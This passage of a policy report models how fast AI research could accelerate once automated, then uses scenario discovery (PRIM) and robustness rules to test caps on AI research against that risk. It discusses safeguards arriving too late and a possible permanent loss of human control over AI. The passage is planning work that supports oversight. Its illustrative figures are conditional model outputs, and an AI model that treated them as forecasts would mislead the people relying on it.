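Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by buying far more of it per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. Data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek gave a σ of 2.58. But experiments may have to grow as the leading models grow. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many experiments of nearly that size each company could run, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible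 in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. They rest on 27 observations, one per company per year, with some guesswork about wages and chips. Whitfill and Wu had no annual figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always a third of what each company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This effectively fixes the number of large experiments, which the second version needs to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year, with experiments using the rest. The two figures may be based on different definitions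 of training, but they are very far apart. The first estimate is also less secure than it looks, because it fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently in one of their checks.

More data from the same years probably won't settle this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly varied amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

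### When some tasks resist automation

The simple model also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, arguing that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

In his model, research consists of many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. Better software makes AI more efficient at tasks it can already do, and it also increases the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Each kind of improvement has its own return:

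efficiency return = λη ÷ β

capability return = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β)

In this model, a 1% rise in A increases efficiency by η (eta) percent and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ (mu) percent. σ describes how well research tasks can replace one another. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both η and μ are above 1. If AI becomes more efficient but learns few new tasks, research is held up by the tasks that still need people. If it learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more work.

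Nobody outside the companies has a full list of research tasks and how far AI has automated each one. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. By his estimate, each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After subtracting the part of the trend that comes from bigger computers, he gets a capability return of 3.45, far above the efficiency return of 1.07. This suggests that the cost of running AI is more likely than hard tasks to hold back an explosion. When he drew 200,000 combinations of the inputs from ranges based on published evidence, both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. In another 37%, only the efficiency return was too low.

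The model has important gaps. It assumes that experiments use no computing power, so it cannot be used to test the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. The share of tasks that only people can do shrinks but never reaches zero, so the model does not describe full automation. It also treats an AI with much better research judgement than any human as just a more efficient worker.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way uneven abilities could slow progress. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall only by half. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, a pattern they call a growth spurt. Some evidence for this comes from a competition to speed up the training of a small language model. AI agents found improvements cheaply at first but gained almost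 nothing after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human contributors kept finding them at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

On the other hand, progress might begin to sustain its own acceleration before AI can do all the research. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, this requires the product of three quantities to be above 1: the return to research, the effect of better AI on research effort, and the effect of better software on AI's capabilities. They put the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second must be at least 0.15. A one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, would therefore have to make research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the recent figure at around 9%, which is probably too high, but the figure is rising.

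### When each round of improvement takes time

In all these equations, an improvement feeds back into research immediately, but a real company has to build, train and test a new system before using it. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can be infinite by some date. If each round takes at least a fixed amount of time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, so A stays finite however much each round adds. Infinite growth needs rounds that shrink quickly towards zero, such as half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, which add up to one year. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink this far.

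The simple model runs into this problem soon after it reaches a tenfold pace. At r = 1.5, progress is ten times as fast after 1.6 years, and A is infinite after 1.8. Nobody needs to take that result seriously to use the earlier part of the curve, but it is a reminder that the model must stop working at some point. (Ord also uses the letter r, for 1 + λ − β. His r matches the one here only when β is 1 or r itself is 1.)

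A minimum generation time could also keep progress below ten times today's rate. If every improvement required a three-month training run, tenfold progress would require each run to deliver two and a half years' worth of progress at today's rate. With software efficiency tripling yearly, that is about a 16-fold gain per run, which isn't impossible but is a much stronger requirement than a smooth curve suggests.

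Chan and colleagues mention that companies could partly avoid the delay by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to shorten the training itself. Some rounds can already take only seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites the software that connects it to its tools, though Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

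He thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly have several phases. Growth would begin at the pace of human research, speed up as AI takes over, settle at a faster but steady rate once the generation time stops shrinking, and finally level off. It might level off well short of the limits of intelligence, for example because one type of chip or one approach to software cannot be improved any further. The steady rate matters most for a planner. Safeguards would never face the conditions in the example if that rate were four times today's pace, but they would at 30 times, even though growth never becomes infinite.

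### When hardware and money join the loop

The models so far hold computing power fixed, which is a reasonable simplification over months. Over several years, better AI could help design chips, automate their production and bring in money to buy more of them. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes how an intelligence explosion might spread in this way to technologies outside AI and to the production of goods and services.

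In their formal model, several quantities grow together, and a matrix (a grid of numbers) shows how strongly each one speeds up the growth of every other. Progress accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a single number for the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues express this as a sum of contributions from the software loop and from economic loops that run through spending on training, data and experiments. If the software loop contributed 0.7 and two economic loops contributed 0.2 each, the total would be 1.1, so progress would accelerate even though none of the loops could cause this alone.

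"Never" in the tables therefore doesn't rule out a later acceleration. In a future where r is 0.8, software progress would slow down after full automation, but hardware and investment might still produce an acceleration years later. A government that had relaxed when software progress slowed would then be unprepared.

The evidence on these wider loops is mixed. AI companies already use revenue and investment to buy more chips, so a version of the loop exists within single firms. Its effect across the economy is hard to see. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over three years. Growth in hardware also depends on local politics. American developers have cancelled $85 billion of data centre projects in the last three years because of opposition and other obstacles.

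### Running several models side by side

A forecaster might try to combine all these models into one. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill explain that they study recursive self-improvement to forecast how capable AI will become. For that purpose, it makes sense to look for the best model and the best numbers to put into it.

An exploratory study has a different purpose, so it can keep the models separate. If one model reaches a tenfold pace in a year and another never does, their average describes neither future, and a policy designed for the average may be wrong in both. Combining the models also requires numbers that nobody has. Cunningham and colleagues count five additional quantities that modellers would have to estimate just to include the economic loops, and they found little direct evidence on how much improvements in AI raise national output. Keeping the models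 separate also lets a critic see which assumption produced a result.

The choice of model can matter more than any number in it. At r = 1.5, raising g from 1.1 to 1.85 means a tenfold pace is reached in 12 months instead of 20. With the fivefold limit on research effort added, that pace is never reached. An analyst could vary the simple model's inputs thousands of times without finding this second result.

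Each model needs ranges for its inputs, and the published estimates, with their margins of error, are a natural starting point. For r, they run from about 0.4 to 3.6. For the pace of software progress, Cunningham and colleagues list figures from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending partly on the size of the training runs and on how much of the development process the figures cover. This gives a g between 0.4 and 2.3. Ranges should be wider where the estimates share a bias, for example if growing computing power has inflated all of them. An input with almost no data needs a range that covers whatever is logically possible. Tadepalli's range for σ starts at zero, where no research task can replace another, and ends at 0.83, the highest value in an existing model of AI and the economy.

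Some inputs are connected, so varying them separately can create impossible futures. For example, if β is 1 and λ cannot exceed 1, r cannot be 1.5. Tadepalli's model divides both returns by the growth in research staff, so faster growth lowers both. The analyst also has to decide whether to include values that only a minority of experts believe. In a study meant for people who disagree, leaving those values out would give the minority a good reason to ignore the results. Including them does little harm, because putting a value in the range does not imply that it is likely.

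### What an unvalidated model can still show

Nobody can check a model of fully automated AI research against past cases, the way engineers check a flood model against past floods, because AI research has never been fully automated. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested equations of this kind against growth of a few percent a year, while an intelligence explosion could involve double-digit rates or much higher ones.

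It isn't even clear what A should measure. Greater efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers, and greater capability gives it better ones, but there is no agreed way to convert one into the other. The choice of scale can also change the shape of a curve. Ord's example is chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. The Elo scale is logarithmic, so the same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. And software for AI research could improve very quickly while the abilities that matter most to the public do not. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to accelerate first in tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. If A improved ten times faster, progress in medicine or biological weapons might therefore speed up by much less than tenfold.

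A model with these weaknesses can still test an argument. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. That isn't a safe inference, because in the simple model with r = 0.8, progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

It can also help decide what to measure. In Tadepalli's model, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while learning all the other inputs together would remove only 24%. These figures depend on his model and input ranges, but they give governments writing reporting rules a reason to ask companies how fast the cost of running their models is falling.

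A model is most useful for planning when it turns a vague worry into a specific condition that people can discuss. Suppose safeguards take two years to set up and work on them begins at full automation. With β = 1 and g = 1.1, they would arrive too late if r were above about 1.4. With g = 1.85, that threshold falls to about 1.25. The officials can use this result without believing that r is that high, because they only need to ask whether they can rule out such values, and the published estimates don't allow that.

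The obvious objection is that this modelling makes guesswork look more precise than it is. "4.1 years" sounds like a finding, but it comes from an equation and a value of r, either of which may be wrong. Someone will quote the figure without its assumptions. The same could easily happen to Tadepalli's 49%, which is the share of his draws that met both conditions. He explicitly says it is not the probability of an explosion, and different ranges would have produced a different share.

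The objection is right about forecasts, and it applies to exploratory studies whenever they start to forecast. If analysts report that a policy fails in 30% of futures, readers will probably take this as a 30% chance of failure. It is safer to report the conditions under which the policy fails. Precision is especially misleading near r = 1, where small differences decide the outcome and the available data are far too rough to detect them. Tadepalli sees no meaningful difference between his estimate of 1.07 for the efficiency return and a median of 0.99 for the smaller of the two returns.

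But avoiding numbers would not remove the guesswork. An official who says there will be plenty of time to react is also making assumptions about how fast AI research can accelerate, and nobody can check assumptions that stay unstated. Writing them down lets opponents replace them with their own. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to go further and attack the core assumptions of influential models, publish how much the results change, and compare predictions with events as evidence arrives. They liken this to the scrutiny climate and economic models receive.

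Even after such scrutiny, a policy that passes in every model might still fail in reality. A failure is more informative if the policy's supporters accept the model and consider its numbers possible, because they then have to explain why that future won't happen or change the policy.

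## Running many futures to find where a policy fails

Once analysts have a model and a range for each input, they can run every policy through a wide spread of futures and record where it fails. They then use scenario discovery, a statistical search for the few conditions that best describe the futures in which a policy fails. The result is a short statement that people can debate without knowing any statistics, such as "the cap fails if progress accelerates strongly and the government takes a year or more to act".

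### Choosing the futures

The simplest design is a grid, in which the analyst picks a few values for each input and tries every combination. Six values of r and four policy lags make 24 futures, few enough to check by hand. But ten inputs with six values each would make about 60 million futures, and a detailed simulation can take minutes to run one.

Latin hypercube sampling needs far fewer runs. To choose 100 futures, the analyst cuts the range of each input into 100 equal slices, draws one value from each slice, and shuffles the values to combine them at random. The 100 runs then test every input at 100 different values, and adding another input does not require more runs. But many combinations never come up. With ten inputs and 100 runs, none of the futures may combine a very high r, a very long lag and a very fast starting pace.

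The analyst also has to decide how often to draw each value. Without agreed probabilities, analysts usually draw evenly from the whole range, as *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) describes. Even sampling makes sure the search reaches every part of the range.

Analysts have no standard number of futures to run. In *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, Bonham (2023) used rules for an American reservoir and 500 futures to develop a way to check whether policies rank in the same order under a smaller set of futures as under a larger one. If they do, the analyst can save the computing time or use it to test more policies.

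### The triggered cap in 24 futures

Suppose the triggered cap, the fourth policy in the running example, is set off when AI progress reaches double its December 2026 pace, and takes effect one policy lag later. For simplicity, assume the policy meets its standard if the cap is in force before progress reaches ten times the December 2026 pace, because the cap then holds progress down until the other safeguards are ready.

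The time formula for the simplest model gives both dates. With β = 1 and g = 1.1, the pace doubles 0.5 ÷ (1.1 × (r − 1)) years after full automation and reaches ten times its starting value after 0.9 ÷ (1.1 × (r − 1)) years. The government has the time in between:

time available = 0.4 ÷ (1.1 × (r − 1)) = 0.364 ÷ (r − 1) years

The policy fails if the lag is longer than this, which means:

policy lag in years × (r − 1) > 0.364

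If r is 1 or below, progress never reaches the trigger or the tenfold pace, so the policy passes. The table shows what happens in each of the 24 futures.

| r | Lag of 0.25 years | Lag of 0.5 years | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1.0 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1.2 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 1.4 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 1.6 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
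| 1.8 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The cap fails in eight of the 24 futures. A full study would run the other three policies through the same futures, so that any difference in the results came from the policies. Storing the calculated dates as well as the passes and failures also helps, because someone may later want to apply a different standard. With a limit of five times today's pace, for example, the cap would fail in nine futures.

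### Drawing a box around the failures

Anyone can see the pattern in this table, but a study with ten inputs has no such table to look at. Analysts therefore use an algorithm, most often the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. PRIM searches for a box, meaning a set of upper or lower limits on some of the inputs, that contains mostly failures. Two numbers describe how good a box is:

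- Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside the box.
- Density is the share of futures in the box that fail.

Machine learning researchers call coverage "recall" and density "precision". A box around the entire grid has 100% coverage, but its density is only 33%, the same as the overall failure rate, so it doesn't help identify where the policy fails.

PRIM starts with that large box and peels it. At each step, the algorithm tests cutting a thin slice off the low or high end of each input, then makes the cut that leaves the highest density. Each slice usually contains 5% or 10% of the remaining futures. These small cuts make the method patient, since a single bad one does little damage. Peeling stops when too few futures are left. The algorithm can then widen the box again wherever this doesn't lower the density, which is called pasting.

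On a coarse grid, each cut removes a whole row or column. There are four possible first cuts:

- Removing r = 0.8 leaves 8 failures in 20 futures, a density of 40%.
- Removing r = 1.8 leaves 5 in 20, or 25%.
- Removing the shortest lag leaves 8 in 18, or 44%.
- Removing the longest lag leaves 4 in 18, or 22%.

The shortest lag therefore goes first. Repeating the comparison gives this sequence:

| Cut | Futures left | Failures left | Density | Coverage |
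|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 8 | 33% | 100% |
| Lag of 0.25 years | 18 | 8 | 44% | 100% |
| Lag of 0.5 years | 12 | 7 | 58% | 87.5% |
| r = 0.8 | 10 | 7 | 70% | 87.5% |
| r = 1.0 | 8 | 7 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| r = 1.2 | 6 | 6 | 100% | 75% |

The analyst can choose any box in the sequence PRIM produces. The box "r at least 1.4, lag at least 1 year" has a density of 100% and a coverage of 75%. The box "r at least 1.2, lag at least 1 year" has 87.5% for both, so it catches one more failure but adds one false alarm. Officials mainly worried about missing a failure would probably choose the wider box.

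Both boxes miss the failure at r = 1.8 with a lag of half a year because their straight sides can't follow the true boundary, which is a curve. Arzamasov mentions a version of PRIM that tilts the box to fit such patterns better, but a tilted box limits a weighted sum of r and the lag, which is much harder to explain to a minister. Decision trees instead divide all the futures into regions, but the regions can change a lot from one sample to the next.

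With more inputs, a box can be accurate but not much use. An example in the EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* has 882 runs, of which 89 are of interest. The first box has a density of 100% but covers only about half of the 89, and it sets limits on six inputs. Few people could keep six conditions in mind while discussing a policy, so an analyst would normally accept a lower density to get a box with two or three conditions.

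A policy can also fail in more than one way. PRIM finds one box at a time, so the analyst sets aside the futures in the first box and searches the rest for another. The Inland Empire water plan failed in dry futures with little recycling, but the website Uncertain Futures describes a second group of wet futures in which recycling worked well and the agency would have paid for more water than it needed. The equivalent failure for AI is a cap that holds back research for no reason, so the running example also records lost months.

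Free software can do all of this. The EMA Workbench is an open-source Python library that draws the samples, runs the model and includes PRIM. The sdtoolkit package for the statistical language R has an open licence, according to RDocumentation's *Scenario Discovery Tools to Support Robust Decision Making* (2014), but its last release was in February 2014. TMIP-EMAT, an open tool for transport planners, also offers PRIM. The 24-future example needs only a spreadsheet.

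### What the government can change

Nobody in government can set r, but ministers and legislators can change the lag. The formula gives them about 22 months to work with if r is 1.2, 11 if it is 1.4, 7 if it is 1.6 and 5.5 if it is 1.8.

The box gives officials a reason to examine each part of the policy lag. If companies report once a year, progress could pass the trigger just after one report, and nobody in government would know until the next. That delay alone could use up the 11 months available at r = 1.4. Monthly reports would reduce it to a month at most. Officials then have to check the figures and sign an order, companies have to comply, and a court may have to hear a challenge. The legislature can settle some of this beforehand, for instance by writing into the law who signs the order and what evidence that person needs.

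Suppose that such preparation keeps the lag to half a year or less. The analyst then runs the improved policy through the futures that are still possible, and it fails in one of 12. Better estimates of r would also be useful, since they would show how much of a hurry there is, but they would not give the government any more time. (An earlier trigger would.)

The improvement depends on the preparation working. If a court suspended the cap for a year, the government would be back inside the box, even though it had planned for a six-month lag. A careful analyst would therefore still test the improved policy against some long lags.

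### Testing new rules for the Colorado River

The US government recently used the same procedure on a much larger scale. The operating rules for Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the two main reservoirs on the Colorado River, expire in 2026. Scientists expect the river to carry less water in future, but they don't agree on how much less or on the probabilities. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains how the agency tested several possible sets of new rules. (The initials stand for decision making under deep uncertainty.)

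Analysts combined 400 river-flow sequences with three starting reservoir levels to make 1,200 futures. They simulated every set of rules in each future, from January 2027 to December 2060.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes how the sequences were chosen. Half came from three sets used in full, based on flows since 1988, on climate models, and on a long drying trend with larger swings between wet and dry years. These left gaps, so the analysts used an algorithm to pick 200 more from two further sets, one of which reshuffles the flows of a severe sixteenth-century drought. At each step, the algorithm added the sequence that differed most from those already chosen. It compared sequences on 13 statistics, such as the driest ten years and the wettest single year, and adjusted for the correlations among many of them.

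Specialists then defined success for each resource, such as water deliveries, hydropower or fish. One standard was that Lake Powell should stay above 3,500 feet in every month, just above the 3,490-foot minimum for generating power.

To describe the failures, the agency applied PRIM to one streamflow statistic at a time, because a single condition is easiest to understand. For each of 15 statistics, the analysts looked for the value at which about 90% of the futures predicted to succeed actually did. Then they chose the statistic that best predicted failure. They wrote their own version of PRIM so that it could test the value from each of the 1,200 futures as a possible limit.

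Under one option, called Supply Driven, Lake Powell is likely to fall below 3,500 feet if the river's flow averages less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year (about 14.7 cubic kilometres) over a ten-year drought. The worst ten years on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. So unless the future is wetter than the recent past, planners should expect this option to fail. They can draw that conclusion without agreeing on a climate model or a probability.

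The agency ran more than 100 analyses covering 17 resources, both of this kind and of how often each option succeeds. It also put a simplified version online, where people could design and test their own rules. By November 2025, the site had 791 registered users, who had created 356 strategies. The agency says the site played a major role in shaping one of the official options.

Despite this work, the states that share the river had not agreed on long-term rules after four years of talks, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026), so the government postponed adopting them. In August 2026 it issued operating rules for 2027 and 2028 only, within a ten-year framework for developing later ones, as the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) reports. Knowing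 which droughts would make each option fail does not settle which state should give up water. Likewise, governments that agreed on when a cap on AI research would fail might still disagree about whose companies should slow down.

The Colorado planners could also compare their failure condition with flow records going back to 1906. For the triggered cap, the failure condition is an r of at least 1.4 together with a long lag, and AI planners can compare that r only with a few rough estimates from years when people still did most of the research.

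### Ways the search can mislead

The failure rate can depend heavily on the ranges tested. With the same model and policy, the cap would have failed in one of 12 futures (8%) if the grid had included only the three lowest values of r, and in seven of 12 (58%) if it had included only the three highest. The full grid is also too narrow for some purposes. It shows no failures at a lag of three months, but at that lag the cap fails if r is above about 2.45, and the published ranges for r extend to 3.6.

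Leaving out extreme values is sometimes reasonable. The Bureau of Reclamation removed 996 of the 5,600 sequences in one of its sets because it considered their very high flows dubious and did not want them to make the whole collection wetter. It published the exact limits it used, so anyone who disagrees can put the sequences back and see what changes.

The grid also treats r and the lag as independent, but a very fast acceleration might frighten a government into acting within weeks. Futures with a high r and a two-year lag would then rarely occur, and three of the eight failures have a two-year lag and an r of at least 1.4. A high r could also lengthen the lag, if companies that were pulling far ahead had more reason to delay their reports and fight the cap in court. In both cases the formula for failure would stay the same, but coverage and density would change, because they are calculated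 by counting futures and some of those futures may be impossible.

A mechanism missing from the model can change the result more than any sampling choice. If full automation made progress five times as fast overnight, the trigger and the tenfold pace would be much closer together, and the condition for failure would become lag × (r − 1) > 0.091. The cap would then fail in 15 of the 24 futures instead of eight. If a shortage of computing power kept progress below ten times today's pace, the cap would fail in none. The formula also assumes that the cap works once it starts. If companies moved the research to data centres abroad, the policy could fail in futures that the table marks as passes.

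PRIM can also find meaningless boxes, because it always returns the best box it can find, even when failures are scattered at random. Suppose a study has 200 futures, as the Inland Empire one did, and each cut removes 5% of those remaining. The first slice then contains ten futures. If the true failure rate in that part of the range is 30%, the rate measured in the slice will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. By the twentieth cut, a slice contains fewer than four futures, so the choice of where to cut is close to guesswork. Arzamasov found that small samples can make the boxes highly random.

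A simple way to check whether a condition matters is to drop it and see how far the box's density falls. Dropping either condition from the box "r at least 1.4, lag at least 1 year" lowers its density from 100% to 58%, so both matter. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert, who adapted PRIM for scenario discovery, added a test of whether a difference like this could be luck. If each of the six futures in the box had a 58% chance of failing, all six would fail about 4% of the time. That would be fairly weak evidence if the analyst didn't already know the formula. Running the search again on new futures is a better test, because a box found by chance will usually move or disappear.

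When the simulation is slow, an analyst has time to run only a limited number of futures. Arzamasov trains a random forest, a standard machine-learning model that averages many decision trees, on those runs. The forest then predicts the result in many more futures, and PRIM searches those. In tests on simulations of an electrical grid and 32 mathematical functions, this reduced the number of runs needed by 75% on average. But if the forest is wrong about some part of the range, PRIM will draw its box around the mistake, so it makes sense to run the real simulation at a few points near the edges of the box.

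The share of futures in which a policy fails depends on how the analyst chooses the futures, so it should not be read as a probability. The cap fails in a third of the grid's 24 futures. If the analyst drew r and the lag evenly between the grid's lowest and highest values, the cap would fail in about 40% of futures. If the analyst instead drew the lags so that each doubling came up equally often, which is how the grid spaces them, the cap would fail in about 27%. The model, its limits and the evidence about AI are the same in all three cases.

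The analysts in the Colorado study deliberately included unusual conditions, so for dry spells lasting from two to 20 years, half or more of the sequences contain one worse than any in the historical record. They rank options by the share of futures in which each succeeds, and they warn that this share is not a likelihood. People can also mistake a single future for a prediction. The Inkstain post *Plan for a specific bad news future on the Colorado* (2014) criticizes readers of an earlier study of the river for picking out one scenario, in which the flow fell by about 9%, and arguing for policies to suit it as though it were the new reality.

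After the search, people can still discuss likelihood, but the question is much narrower. For the triggered cap, an official who expects a one-year lag has to judge only whether r could be above about 1.36. For colleagues who expect a six-month lag, the threshold is about 1.73.

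## Choosing a standard of robustness

Every policy does badly in some futures, so knowing where the triggered cap fails doesn't show whether another policy would be better. An immediate cap copes with a fast acceleration but holds back research needlessly if no acceleration comes. Planners without agreed probabilities need another rule for weighing a good result in one future against a bad result in another. Several such rules exist, and they can rank the same policies differently even when applied to the same figures.

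The table gives illustrative losses for the four policies in three futures. Zero is the best possible result, and higher numbers are worse. Each figure combines the harm from AI with the losses from delay, though a real study would record the two separately.

| Policy | Progress fizzles | Progress speeds up slowly | Progress speeds up fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pace to companies | 0 | 40 | 100 |
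| Immediate cap | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Reporting and preparation | 3 | 25 | 90 |
| Triggered cap | 5 | 10 | 45 |

The triggered cap has little downside in the first two futures, but in the third it takes effect too late to prevent all of the harm.

### Five rules applied to the same losses

Let L(p, f) be the loss from policy p in future f. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed judging each policy by its worst result:

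worst loss of p = the largest L(p, f) in any future f

The immediate cap is best by this rule because it never loses more than 30, while the triggered cap can lose 45. The rule considers only the worst future, so the triggered cap would still come second even if it lost nothing in the first two futures. Some analysts soften the rule slightly. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes a study of four reservoirs in Vietnam that judged each set of operating rules by its tenth-worst result in 1,000 simulations, so that a few freak results could not determine the choice.

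Leonard Savage, another statistician, used regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done there:

regret of p in f = L(p, f) − the smallest loss that any listed policy has in f

Savage's rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss any policy achieves there, which is 0, 10 and 20 in the three futures. The immediate cap has regrets of 30, 10 and 0, and the triggered cap has regrets of 5, 0 and 25. The triggered cap is the better choice under this rule because its largest regret is 25, compared with 30 for the immediate cap.

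A much older rule, associated with Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives every future equal weight:

average loss of p = the sum of L(p, f) over all futures ÷ the number of futures

The triggered cap wins again, with an average of 20 against 23.3.

Satisficing means judging a policy by whether it meets a stated minimum standard, not by whether it is the best. If T is the largest acceptable loss, the rule is to choose the policy with the highest score on this measure:

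share of futures passed by p = the number of futures in which L(p, f) ≤ T ÷ the number of futures

The Inland Empire and Colorado River studies counted futures in this way. With a standard of "at most 30", the immediate cap passes in all three futures and the triggered cap passes in two. With "at most 10", the immediate cap passes in none and the triggered cap still passes in two.

| Policy | Worst loss | Largest regret | Average loss | Futures with a loss of at most 30 | Futures with a loss of at most 10 |
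|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pace to companies | 100 | 80 | 46.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Immediate cap | 30 | 30 | 23.3 | 3 | 0 |
| Reporting and preparation | 90 | 70 | 39.3 | 2 | 1 |
| Triggered cap | 45 | 25 | 20 | 2 | 2 |

Info-gap analysis, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before the policy fails. In Ben-Haim (2001), in *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, robustness is a policy's immunity to failure:

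robustness of p = the largest distance α such that L(p, f) ≤ T in every future within α of the best estimate

For example, with a policy lag of one year, the triggered cap fails if the returns to research effort, r, exceed about 1.36. If the best estimate of r is 1.2, the cap's robustness is therefore about 0.16. With a lag of six months, the cap fails above 1.73, and its robustness is 0.53. But if the best estimate is 1.89, the figure from language models, the cap has no robustness with either lag.

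The starting point can matter just as much in the loss table. If the standard is a loss of at most 20 and distance is measured by counting columns, an analyst who starts from the future in which progress fizzles will prefer the triggered cap, which meets the standard there and in the next column. An analyst who starts from the fast future will prefer the immediate cap for the same reason.

McPhail, Maier and colleagues, in *Robustness Metrics*, consider info-gap unsuited to deep uncertainty because it tests a policy only around one expected future. It also assumes that uncertainty grows at the same rate for every input, so someone who varies both r and the lag has to decide how many months of lag are equivalent to 0.1 of r. Defenders reply that the best estimate is still the best information available, and that it is useful to know how wrong it can be before the policy fails. That is reasonable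 when an engineer has one good estimate, but less so for r, which has several conflicting estimates.

### Why the rules disagree

McPhail and colleagues break each rule down into three choices. The first is whether to score a policy by its actual loss, its regret or a pass-fail test. The second is which futures to count, and the third is how to combine the scores. Two rules usually rank a pair of policies the same way if the rules are built from similar choices or if one policy does better in most of the futures counted, and the choice of rule hardly matters if one policy does better in every future.

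The triggered cap does better than reporting and preparation in both accelerating futures, and only slightly worse if progress fizzles. It scores at least as well in every column of the results table. The ranking of the two caps reverses between the first future and the last, so the choice between them depends on the rule.

McPhail and colleagues suggest matching the rule to the problem. A city must not run out of water, so a pass-or-fail standard suits its water supply. If its managers also worry about building reservoirs nobody needs, they can use regret to measure the overspending. The more severe the consequences of failure, the more weight the worst futures should get. A government planning for AI has all of these concerns, because it needs safeguards in time, it doesn't want to hold back research unnecessarily, and failure could be permanent.

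They associate a demanding standard with strong aversion to risk, but this generalisation does not hold in the loss table. The demanding standard of "at most 10" favours the triggered cap, which has the worse result in the fast future, while the looser standard of "at most 30" favours the immediate cap. A safe, mediocre policy can fail a very high standard in every future, which leaves only risky policies.

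The economist Leonid Hurwicz offered a way to state the degree of caution openly. His rule gives a weight w to a policy's worst loss and the rest to its best:

score of p = w × worst loss + (1 − w) × best loss

The immediate cap has the lowest score if w is above 0.5, the triggered cap if w is between about 0.08 and 0.5, and leaving the pace to companies if w is below that. Officials can at least see how pessimistic they have to be to prefer each policy, although the rule takes no account of the middle future.

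Another option is to report the average and the spread separately. *How robust is a robust policy?* applied five measures of robustness to a policy for making Europe's energy system more sustainable, and found this separation very valuable for showing the trade-off between the two. The immediate cap's average loss is 3.3 points higher than the triggered cap's, but its losses range only from 20 to 30, while the triggered cap's range from 5 to 45. A cautious government might well accept the higher average in exchange for the narrower range. The same study recommends using several measures. This seems right for AI too, since choosing a policy that does best under only one measure requires an argument for relying on that measure.

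### Scoring a catastrophe

In the loss table, the worst result is two and a half times as bad as leaving companies alone during a slow acceleration. That ratio is probably far too low if the fast future could end in a permanent loss of human control over AI.

If analysts multiply every loss in the fast future by ten, the immediate cap's loss there becomes 200 and the triggered cap's becomes 450. The triggered cap's largest regret rises from 25 to 250, while the immediate cap's stays at 30, so the immediate cap is better under the regret rule. It is also better under equal weights, with an average loss of 83 compared with 155 for the triggered cap.

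A much smaller change would have been enough. The immediate cap wins on regret once losses in the fast future exceed 1.2 times their original values, and on equal weights once they exceed 1.4 times. Nobody can score a loss of control to within 20%, so the triggered cap's win on regret in the original table was unreliable.

Under the standard of "at most 30", by contrast, the immediate cap, the triggered cap and reporting with preparation tie after the multiplication, because each passes in two of the three futures. Their losses in the fast future are 200, 450 and 900, but a pass-or-fail count treats a narrow miss and a catastrophe alike. The running example's tenfold standard has the same weakness, because it counts safeguards as failures whether they arrive a week or three years late. Analysts who use it should also record how late the safeguards are.

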